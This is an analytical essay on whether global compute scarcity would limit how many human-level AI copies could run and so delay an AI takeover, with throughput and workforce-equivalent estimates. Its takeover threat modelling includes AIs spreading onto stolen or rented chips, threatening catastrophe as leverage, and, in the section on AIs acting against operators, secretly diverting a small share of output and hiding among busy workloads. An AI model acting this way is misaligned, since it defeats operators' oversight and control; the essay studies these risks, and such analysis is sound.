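# How many AI copies would amount to a credible takeover threat?

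## The compute-scarcity argument and the number it depends on

In research on the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), a "takeover" means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. According to the compute-scarcity argument, this could not happen for some years, even if AI became as capable as people, because the world would have too few chips to supply the computing power, or "compute", needed to run enough capable AIs.

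An AI model needs chips for training, when it acquires its abilities, and for inference, when it is run to produce output. Training ties up an enormous number of chips, often for months. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, and many groups of chips can load the same file, so the model can run in many places at once. Each running instance, working on its own task, is an AI copy.

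Running AI copies takes chips because a language model performs a great many calculations for every token it reads or writes. A token is a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Engineers count the calculations in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Since chips differ, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip announced in 2022) that would supply the same computing power. One H100 runs at very roughly a thousand trillion FLOP/s on the kind of arithmetic AI models use.

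With those terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. Every AI copy needs chips to run on.
2. The world has a limited number of chips.
3. So when AI first reaches human level, only a few such AIs can run at once.
4. A few human-level AIs cannot overpower humanity.
5. So humanity has a period of protection, which lasts until there are chips for enough of them.

AI copies need chips to run, and in 2026 users felt the shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how, in late March, heavy users of Anthropic's model Claude began to hit their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. This is good evidence that demand had outrun supply, but poor evidence that the number of copies was small, since a company can turn customers away while running a vast number of copies for those it serves.

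Limited computing power does not necessarily mean few AI copies. Training a large language model takes several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computing power than running one instance of it, so whoever can train the first human-level AI probably already has the chips to run many copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, an essay from 2024, argues from this gap that there will be a "compute overhang", in which the hardware for many powerful AIs already exists when the software arrives.

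The best defense of the scarcity argument is inference scaling, which means getting better answers from a model by using more computation on each request. If the first human-level AI reaches that level only by working through each problem at enormous length, each copy will need far more computing power, and the same chips will support fewer copies. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists both effects that matter here: fewer copies running at the same time, and a higher cost for the first human-level AI.

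People also disagree about how long such a cost would last. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do usually omit the cost of the work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that the cost of each use can be significant in the short run, but doubts that it persists, because the price of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly. Both can be right, because the newest ability may be expensive every year while last year's becomes cheap. In that case, scarcity protects against each new level of ability only briefly.

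### "Few" compared with what?

The compute-scarcity argument uses "few" in two senses. Its conclusion about chips is that there will be few human-level AIs compared with the human workforce, or with the AI populations people expect later. But the claim that a few human-level AIs cannot overpower humanity only works if "few" means fewer than a takeover would require. That claim is probably true of three AIs. Ten thousand skilled workers are also few compared with the workforce of a large country, but counting chips can't tell us whether that many could seize control of the country.

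Two quantities make the gap visible. The starting population, N0, is the amount of human-level AI work that can run when AI first reaches the required ability. The takeover threshold, N\*, is the amount that would be enough for a credible takeover threat. The argument works only if N0 is smaller than N\*. Someone who leaves N\* blank can be right about every chip in the world and still have no grounds for saying that anyone is protected. (How long the protection lasts depends on how far N0 falls short of N\*, and on the growth factor g, the number by which the possible AI population multiplies each year.)

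Both quantities need a unit, and "copies" is a bad one. One copy might write a report in two minutes that takes a person two days, while another might grind away for a week at something a person does before lunch. The more useful unit is the human-equivalent: the amount of AI activity that does as much work as one full-time human worker on the same tasks. The number of human-equivalents is then

N = sK / w

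where K is the number of tokens that all the chips can produce in a day, s is the share of that output available to the AIs in question, and w is the number of tokens it takes to do one human workday of work. The product sK is the tokens those AIs can actually spend each day. Dividing by w turns tokens into workdays, and a group that gets through N workdays of work every day is doing the work of N people.

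As an example with invented numbers, suppose the world has 1,000 chips and each can produce 100 million tokens a day, so K is 100 billion. If the AIs can use a tenth of this, s is 0.1 and they have 10 billion tokens a day. If one human workday's worth of work takes a million tokens, N is 10 billion divided by 1 million, or 10,000 human-equivalents.

The number of copies needed depends on their speed. If each copy writes 100 tokens a second around the clock, it produces 8.64 million tokens a day, so the 10 billion tokens would keep about 1,160 copies busy. Together they would do the work of 10,000 people, with each copy doing between eight and nine human workdays' worth per day.

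If inference scaling raises the number of tokens needed for a day's work from 1 million to 100 million, the same chips still run about 1,160 copies, but N drops to 100. Each copy now needs more than eleven days to do what a person does in one. Counting copies or chips would not reveal this change.

N is the product of s, K and w, so errors in the three terms multiply too. If each term could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true N could be up to a thousand times larger or smaller than the estimate.

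The share s also warrants some caution. It should count only the AIs that would act together against human wishes, which need not be all the AIs running that day. An AI sorting invoices for a bank adds to the threat only if it would join them. The share can also change overnight, through theft or a decision to give AI systems more of the chips, even if no new chips are made. Finally, the equation applies only to work the AI can do. If a model cannot do a task at any length, giving it more tokens will not produce a workday's worth of that work.

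### What would count as a credible threat

N\* is the number that would be enough for a "credible threat", and that phrase has at least three readings.

On the most demanding reading of "credible takeover threat", the AIs could defeat or outmanoeuvre everyone who tried to stop them with the numbers and resources they have at the start. This reading gives the highest threshold, and it suits the scarcity argument best because numbers matter in such a contest.

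On a weaker reading, a credible threat requires only that the AIs could start a process that humans cannot stop. The starting group might be far too small to beat anyone, as long as it can survive and grow. In the equation, it can grow without new chips in two ways. One is to spread onto more of the existing chips, by stealing access or by earning money and renting them, which raises s. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found no decisive barrier to uncontrolled AI agents multiplying to a large scale.

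The other way is to improve the software, so that the same work takes fewer tokens, or tokens that each take less compute. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems improve AI software, and the better systems then improve it faster, with no extra hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the possibility that AI could pass from human level to far beyond it this way in a few months or years. It treats a shortage of compute as the best objection to the idea, but one that matters only in the late stages. If that is right, the scarcity argument has a problem whatever the number of copies, because it is about human-level AIs, and the AIs might not stay at human level for as long as the protection is supposed to last.

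On the weakest reading of "credible takeover threat", the AIs need only be able to do great damage, for instance by releasing an engineered disease or wrecking a power grid. Such damage is not itself a takeover, but it can be a means to one, since a group able to cause a catastrophe can bargain by threatening it. The number of copies needed might be very low, conceivably a single capable AI with the right access.

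In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) divide the usual disaster scenarios into those that depend on a single extraordinary feat, such as designing a lethal virus, and those in which AIs gradually displace people by doing a great deal of ordinary work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly everything people can.) They write that cost is irrelevant to the single feat because it "need be done only once". They are referring to superintelligent AI, well above human level, but the same reasoning applies to any harm that a small team could manage. Compute scarcity limits how much work AIs can do in total, so it offers almost no protection against an act that takes little work.

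So the same population can be harmless or alarming, depending on whether the threshold is winning outright or starting a process nobody can stop. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning would take a million human-equivalents and starting an unstoppable process would take a thousand. The 10,000 in the example would be one per cent of the first threshold and ten times the second. Two people who agree on every fact about chips could therefore disagree about whether the AIs are far too few or it is already too late.

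### Who relies on scarcity, and how heavily

A modest version of the scarcity argument holds only that powerful AI will arrive more gradually. GovAI's report takes this view, as does Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, which suggests that human-level AI might at first cost more than human labour and so leave time to study it. *COT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers usually train a model first and teach it to behave afterwards. If its most dangerous abilities appear only when it gets a very large amount of computation to think with, they can make it safe before anyone supplies that much. ("COT" is chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers.) A commenter raised what seems a fair objection, that somebody still has to find out what the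 model would do with a hundred times the computation, and that simply trying it is a bad way to learn. None of this requires a value for N\*, because having fewer AIs at the start would slow things down wherever the threshold lies.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely much more heavily on cost. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, by multiplying the probabilities of ten necessary steps. The least likely step, at 16%, was that running the AI would cost under $25 for each hour of human-equivalent work. A high price would limit the number of AIs much as scarce compute would, since few people will run many AIs at a thousand dollars an hour. They still agreed that AGI is a potential existential threat, and they were explicit that superhuman but expensive AI would not meet their criteria. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of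 the chance of takeover, and even someone who accepted the whole calculation would have to worry separately about a small number of very capable, very expensive systems.

Tim Dettmers, a professor who also works at the Allen Institute for AI, goes furthest. *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) uses the physical limits of computing to dismiss AGI and superintelligence altogether. He argues that moving data around a chip takes more resources relative to computation as transistors shrink, and that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. He also holds that AI chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since had only one-off improvements, which are now nearly used up. A week later, Dan Fu of the cloud company Together AI replied that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have and that better software could improve performance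 by another order of magnitude. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his post.

In January 2026 Dettmers made a milder point, closer to the scarcity argument, that even an agent able to do everything could not do it all at once, because chips are finite, so people will want to decide what it works on. That is sensible when people assign the work, but as an argument about takeover it assumes that people stay in charge of s, which is the point in question. The larger claim that chip performance has stalled, if true, would make K grow more slowly, since each new chip would add no more than the last. But factories could keep making the same chip in greater numbers, and the chips already in data centres would keep running.

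## How much computing power could run AI copies, and who controls it

In N = sK / w, the hardware terms are K, the chips' daily token output, and s, the AIs' share of that output. Counting chips isn't enough to determine either one, because the same chip can generate about forty times as many tokens on one kind of request as on another, and the company that owns a chip is often not the company that uses it.

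### How chips produce tokens

A language model processes a request in two stages. During "prefill", it processes the whole input in parallel, including any documents and earlier conversation. It stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (short for "keys and values") to avoid recalculating them. During "decode", it writes the output one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch both the cache and the model's weights (the numbers in its file).

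Arithmetic speed limits prefill, because thousands of input tokens go through the weights together and keep the chips busy calculating. Memory speed limits decode, because the chips must read nearly the whole model from memory to write a single token, and they do little arithmetic with it.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how fast hardware can run Kimi K2.6, then the most capable model whose weights anyone could download. Its trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. At one read per token, a 1,000-token answer takes about 0.87 seconds. If the rack served only one user, most of its capacity for arithmetic would go unused.

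Operators get round this by batching, which means answering many requests together. One trip through the weights then serves the whole batch, and each request adds only the time needed to fetch its own cache. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, a batch of B requests needs roughly

arithmetic time = 1.5B milliseconds

memory time = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The rack can start calculating on the next batch's input while it is still fetching data for this batch's output, so a batch takes as long as the slower of the two steps. Up to about 869 requests, fetching data from memory is slower, and a bigger batch raises total output because more requests share the fixed 869 milliseconds. Beyond that point, calculation is slower, and adding requests only makes everyone wait longer. At the crossover, the rack would write 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or nearly 670,000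 a second.

Real hardware has the same trade-off between total output and speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system by MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Going from 5 simultaneous requests to 1,536 multiplied total output by about 60 but cut the speed of each request from 161 tokens a second to 32. The owner of a data centre can therefore run a few fast copies or many slow ones, which together produce far more output.

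Long inputs slow the model down. It has more to process before it produces any output, and the arithmetic grows faster than the input because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. The cache also gets bigger, so each output token takes longer to produce. With 25,000 tokens of input, the crossover comes at 130 requests instead of 869.

### What the world's chips could produce

Epoch AI applied this model to all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million chips that made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, measured in FLOP/s. The calculation required each user to get at least 35 tokens a second and allowed for a common technique in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

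On paper, the chips could write 36 billion tokens a second in response to the short requests. Actual chips do worse than their specifications, so Epoch AI adjusted the model to match 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor that appears to share the same design. The best fit had the chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds for each token. With those corrections the answers were:

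| Input per request | Output per request | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million tokens |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom row, mostly because the chips have to read more input for each token they write. On the long requests, they read 128 tokens for every one they write. Total throughput, counting input and output, falls by less than a factor of three, from about 180 billion tokens a second on the short requests to 65 billion on the long ones.

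Agents are the systems that matter for a takeover, and their inputs tend to be long because they work through tasks in many steps. At each step, the input can include the agent's instructions, the files it has opened, the results of its actions and its earlier reasoning. Epoch AI notes that coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens. An AI running a project over days or weeks would presumably have inputs at least that long, so the 500 million figure fits best.

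This estimate is probably low for this model, though, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange, with all 128,000 tokens processed from scratch. Most of a real agent's input stays the same from one step to the next, so the operator can reuse the cache from earlier steps. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes the benchmark runs, notes that long conversations can overfill the chips' own memory, so operators move parts of the cache to slower storage. Reuse therefore has drawbacks, but it saves a lot of arithmetic. When Epoch AI converts engineers' AI budgets into tokens, it assumes that 80% of the input is billed at the lower price for cached text. The average request in agentic coding is also closer to 25,000 tokens than 128,000.

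A larger model would lower this estimate. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, already 8 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Kimi sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token takes nearly four times as much computing to produce, and the same computing power would generate about 130 million tokens a second instead of 500 million.

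The calibration is also somewhat uncertain. Before the corrections, the model overestimated the benchmark results by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller in the runs with the highest output, which most resemble a busy data centre, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the estimate for a full rack is an extrapolation.

The rest of this section uses a billion tokens a second as a round figure for the output of all the world's computing power at the end of 2025. The 500 million figure comes from 40% of that computing power, so all of it would produce 1.25 billion if the other chips did equally well, but older chips probably do somewhat worse. A billion tokens a second would keep about 29 million copies of Kimi K2.6 running continuously at 35 tokens a second each. The number of workers they would replace depends on w.

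### How many chips there are, and how fast capacity is growing

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, or about 12 million if they take six.

The stock has grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 alone. That is equal to a tenth of everything sold up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

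*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate for long enough, the total stock of computing power will grow at about the same rate, because the newest chips will make up most of it.

But H100-equivalents count FLOP/s, and an agent's speed depends heavily on memory. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, presented an Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index expresses the result in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300 chip instead of FLOP/s. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, then combined the index with data on chip sales. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. (The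 comparison used 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI.)

If the stock grew 2.6-fold during 2026, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A forecast of the number of AI copies based on that growth would be too low by a factor of nearly two after one year. Over three years at the same rates, computing power would grow 18-fold and agent capacity 97-fold.

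One measurement is weak support for assuming three years of growth at 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has risen in spurts, as customers move to each new generation of chips, and the measured year may have included one. The May model gives a lower rate for token output, 3.4 times a year with the size of the AI model held fixed, because memory speed grows 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4, and the slower of the two limits output in the long run. Either rate would soon produce very large populations of AI copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two more years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents.

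### One developer's chips

Suppose a single company develops the first human-level AI and runs it only on the chips it already uses. Epoch AI estimates from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That was 10% to 15% of the world's operating supply. Anthropic probably had over a million and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are harder to assess, because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, such as ranking posts and renting out computing power. The five together probably had less than half the world's total.

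So s is about 0.1 to 0.15 for a leading developer, which gives it 100 to 150 million of the billion tokens a second. That is enough to run three or four million copies at 35 tokens a second each. Running that many would mean stopping all training and research and cutting off every customer, unless the copies serving customers belong to the group in question. A company is unlikely to do this on the day it finishes a new model, but it could switch a large part of its chips to running copies quite quickly, since the decision would be its own.

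"Its own chips" is a loose phrase here, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cloud companies also run the two developers' models for their own customers, on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of the developers' totals. Counting those chips might add around 25% to each total. A developer's model can therefore run on chips that the developer has no operational control over.

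### Could the first AGIs take over most of the world's chips?

At the other extreme, s is close to 1, and nearly every AI chip in the world runs the AIs in question. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks something near this would happen soon after the first AGIs appear, because their owners could outbid everyone else for chips. If an hour on a chip produces at least an hour of skilled work, it is worth more to an AGI's owner than to a firm using it to choose which advertisements to show. *Counting AGIs*, which estimates how many such systems could run at first, limits them to the developer's own chips. Other companies have contracts for the remaining chips, rivals would not want to give up their own, and security rules would keep the model off hardware the developer does not trust.

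The point about rivals looks weaker than it once did. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic, a direct competitor, all of its Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI. These firms sold computing power to a competitor because it was growing fast and could pay, as Byrnes would predict.

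Contracts and construction times are a better reason to expect delay. Anthropic's newer deals with Amazon and Google will supply their full capacity only over several years. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their supply each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. That is fast for an industry, but much slower than gaining most of the chips soon after the first AGI. However, the companies in this example sell AI that falls short of AGI. An AI that could replace skilled workers outright would bring in more money and support higher bids for computing power, so the scenario Byrnes has in mind would likely move faster than the 2026 pace.

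A developer afraid of theft could well keep its best model on a few guarded sites, but it would give up a lot of income, and OpenAI and Anthropic already depend on other companies' data centres. National borders may restrict where a model runs more than fear of theft does. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An American developer might eventually rent most of the computing power in the United States, but it seems unlikely to rent much of China's.

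It seems better to base the starting population, N0, on the developer's own chips, since even a very rich bidder needs time to sign contracts and install a model elsewhere. Byrnes's argument then mainly affects growth. If the world's token output grows 3.4-fold each year and the developer's share of it rises by a third, the number of tokens available to its AIs grows about 4.5-fold. Even going from 10% of the world's chips to all of them would only multiply N by ten, less than the 40-fold difference between short and long requests.

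### When demand outruns supply

This bidding would take place in a market that is already tight. Epoch AI compares its supply figures with several rough measures of demand. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, of which perhaps 130 million were output. Among heavy users, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including around a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough to buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

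If every software engineer who uses AI daily did so at those rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With long inputs, the GB200 and GB300 chips could supply 500 million. Demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. The demand figures are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows what share of the tokens comes from large models rather than small, cheap ones. Hourly chip rental prices, which rose by around 30% in early 2026, are better evidence.

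A shortage of this kind changes s but not K, since the chips are all there and working. A developer can expand onto idle chips without taking them from anyone, but when every chip is busy, it has to displace a paying customer. If it can't afford to, its share stays the same. This supports the claim in *Counting AGIs* about the first few months.

A long chip shortage supports Byrnes's view. Epoch AI expects higher prices to push everyday users towards smaller models and reserve the largest for the most valuable work, such as programming. Chips would go to whoever earns the most from them. If that is the owner of the first AGI, scarcity would help to concentrate the world's computing power on AGI. The compute-scarcity argument depends on the AIs being short of chips, but in such a market most of the shortage could fall on everyone else.

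### AIs acting against their operators

AIs working secretly against the people who run them would have to manage with much less computing power. They could not bid openly for a data centre, and somebody would probably notice if a tenth of the world's chips stopped doing what their owners wanted. The size of their share is guesswork, but a thousandth, for illustration, would give them a million tokens a second out of a billion. That is enough to keep about 29,000 copies writing at 35 tokens a second, and would take about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1% of Colossus 2.

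The AIs could reach such a figure without having any chips to themselves. If a developer with 12% of the world's computing power ran one model on all of it, the copies could get slightly more than a thousandth of the world's tokens by diverting 1% of their output to their own purposes, while doing exactly what the developer asked with the other 99%.

The limit on a hidden share like this one is how closely people watch what their chips are doing, which varies. Money and contracts don't limit it directly. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of AI chips reaching China through Malaysia despite American export controls. This suggests that a lot of computing power can end up outside the control of the authorities meant to track it. It shows little about what an AI could manage, because the smugglers were people with warehouses and shipping firms.

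A chip shortage could make hidden use of computing power easier or harder to spot. When customers are waiting for chips, an operator has a strong reason to find out where missing capacity has gone. But a data centre at full capacity is also running millions of long agent sessions, and a few thousand more would look much like the rest.

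## Converting AI output into human-equivalent workers

How much work 29,000 hidden AI copies could do depends on w, the number of tokens an AI needs to do what a person does in one workday. Analysts have estimated w by comparing AI's computation with the brain's, by comparing its output with the speed at which people produce words, and by counting the tokens it uses on jobs of known length. These estimates vary much more than estimates of how many chips exist.

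### Brain computation

The oldest method, which doesn't use tokens, estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to match a human brain, then divides the available computing power by that number. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. An H100 runs at very roughly that speed, so this method counts each chip as about one human brain.

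Carlsmith gave most weight to a count of the signals passing between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which carry these signals, and a typical neuron fires once every 1 to 10 seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model each signal's effect gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. As a check, he scaled up an image-recognition program according to the share of the brain that does similar work. The result fell in much the same range, though he described two of the inputs as "very made-up".

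Byrnes argues for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which he considers a cautious upper limit. He uses the lower part of the range for signals and allows only about 1 FLOP for each, because much of what a neuron does with its inputs may be simple logic. He also expects that writing the brain's method of learning directly for a chip would take much less computation than simulating the neurons, just as multiplying two numbers directly is much faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Others have replied that the chemistry of learning could take a thousand times more computation than he allows, and that chips handle the brain's sparse wiring badly.

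Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, found published estimates for the brain ranging from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. Using that median instead of Byrnes's figure divides the estimated number of workers by 10,000.

Even if we knew exactly how much computation the brain performs, we would not know how efficiently a particular AI uses its own. Carlsmith compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would work. The count also doesn't show how many a bad builder would use. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, performs 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token. At the brain figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it could therefore write 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second, enough for a full-length novel in under a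 minute and a half. Using the brain figure as the computation needed for one GPT-5 worker assumes that GPT-5 must write that much text to match one person's thinking.

### Words per second

Another approach divides the AI's output by the number of words a person gets through in the same time. It is hard to decide which of the person's words to count. People type at about 52 words a minute and read at about 238. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a person's inner monologue at 100 tokens, or 75 words, a minute, while Epoch AI puts the speed of thought at 380 words a minute. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, allowed 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, as a deliberately generous total for everything a person writes, says and thinks.

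| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second | Tokens in an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 52 | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 75 | 1.7 | 48,000 |
| Reading | 238 | 5.3 | 152,000 |
| Thinking (Epoch AI) | 380 | 8.4 | 243,000 |
| Writing, speech and thought (Davidson) | 600 | 13.3 | 384,000 |

The allowance rises by a factor of 11 or 12 from the top row to the bottom, a small spread compared with that of the brain estimates. But every row depends on the assumption that one AI token accomplishes as much as one token of human language, which can be badly wrong in either direction. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would "use" at thinking speed. On a difficult programming problem, a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning, much of it about ideas that fail. People also do a lot of thinking without words,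 as when a mechanic listens to an engine.

Word rates don't measure the quality of the work. A primitive chatbot that wrote fluent nonsense at 8.4 tokens a second would count as a full-time worker, just like a model that could run a laboratory.

### Tokens per finished task

The more direct test is to give an AI a job that takes a person a known amount of time and count the tokens it uses. Epoch AI did this with METR's software tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Over an eight-hour day, that is 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the thinking-speed figure.

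This is the best of the conversions because it counts tokens against completed work, but it depends on accurate human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the people it timed had little background in the tasks, so they probably took longer than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. For some tasks, METR had no reliable timings and used experts' estimates. If a regular employee could do a "one-hour" task in 20 minutes, an AI that completes it has done 20 minutes of that employee's work, and counting it as an hour makes the number of human-equivalents three times too high.

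Failed attempts use tokens too. If a model succeeds one time in four and somebody can easily tell which attempt worked, a finished task takes about four attempts' worth of tokens. Otherwise, w should also include the work of checking, which may be more than the work of the attempts.

The token count also depends on whether it includes input. Milkweed's *Compute as People* cites figures from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which agents worked for eight hours at a time. An average run used 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. A workday is therefore about half a million tokens if only output counts, or about 30 million if input counts too. Either choice is fine if K uses the same one, but mixing them would make N wrong by a factor of about 60.

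Milkweed avoids the problem by using prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of AI use did work that took a person 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of expert work. Renting an H100 for an hour cost about twice that, so Milkweed concludes that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert labour, for tasks that models can already do. Over a full day, one chip would do 48 hours of work, the same as six people on eight-hour shifts. A weakness of this method is that the price of AI use includes the seller's profit. If competition halved that price, the estimated number of workers per chip would double, even though the chips would be no faster.

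### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI combined word rates and task costs to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It used press reports to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. In practice chips run well below their rated speed, so Epoch's estimate implies about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens.

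An estimate based on usage was similar. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software brought the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Dividing 19 trillion tokens per day by 240,000, the number a person would produce in a workday at thinking speed, gives about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens an AI needs to do a workday's tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI was unsure how many human tokens a GPT-5 token is worth, so it combined both approaches and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

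These workers exist only for tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI also tried the brain method. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ FLOP is a little more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that is equivalent to about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI said this was around 500 times smaller than its own estimate. That ratio matches neither the 7 million figure, which is 60 to 70 times as large, nor the 80 million figure, which is 700 to 800 times as large.

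Part of the remaining gap comes from working hours. The brain calculation gives the number of brains that could run day and night, whereas the other methods count eight hours of work as one worker's day. A machine that matched a brain for 24 hours would therefore do three days' work. With that correction, the chips support about 350,000 human-equivalents, and the 7 million figure is only about 20 times as large.

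The 7 million may also be too high because chips produce fewer tokens a second when inputs are long. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens came largely from chats, which tend to be short, and work out at about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. Epoch AI later estimated a rate of only about 60 for requests with 128,000 tokens of input. The two estimates assume different models, so the comparison is rough. But if OpenAI had used all those chips for agents with long inputs, and output had dropped to the lower rate, the median would have been closer to 1 million.

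### Hours, speed and weaker models

The formula N = sK / w divides the tokens AI produces in a full day by the tokens in a human workday, so N already includes the work AI does at night. Multiplying N by three because AI does not sleep would count that work twice. The multiplication is necessary when starting from a rate per second, because dividing tokens per second by Davidson's 13.3 gives the number of workers who never stop. Each of them does three people's shifts, or 4.2 people's if weekends count too.

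Estimates can also err in the other direction. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, defines a digital employee as an agent that writes 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. However, its chip count reserves hardware for each employee for all 168 hours of the week. If other agents used the idle time, the same chips would support 4.2 times as many employees. The post also suggests that such an agent might produce 10 to 100 times as much code or documentation as a person. Its "employees" are therefore running copies that work human hours, and counting them is of little help in estimating w.

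Speed needs no separate correction, because a copy that writes twice as fast produces twice as many tokens, and K already includes them. Davidson's list of AI's advantages includes factors of ten for speed, two for motivation and three for hours. *Counting AGIs* keeps only the factor for hours, which seems right. An AI may never get bored, but it may waste the time this saves by repeating work without making progress.

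A word rate does need a correction when the AI takes more tokens than a person to do the same thing. *Counting AGIs* calls this "capabilities per token". A value of 0.1 means that the AI needs ten tokens where a person needs one. The formula in the post is

population = compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capabilities per token)

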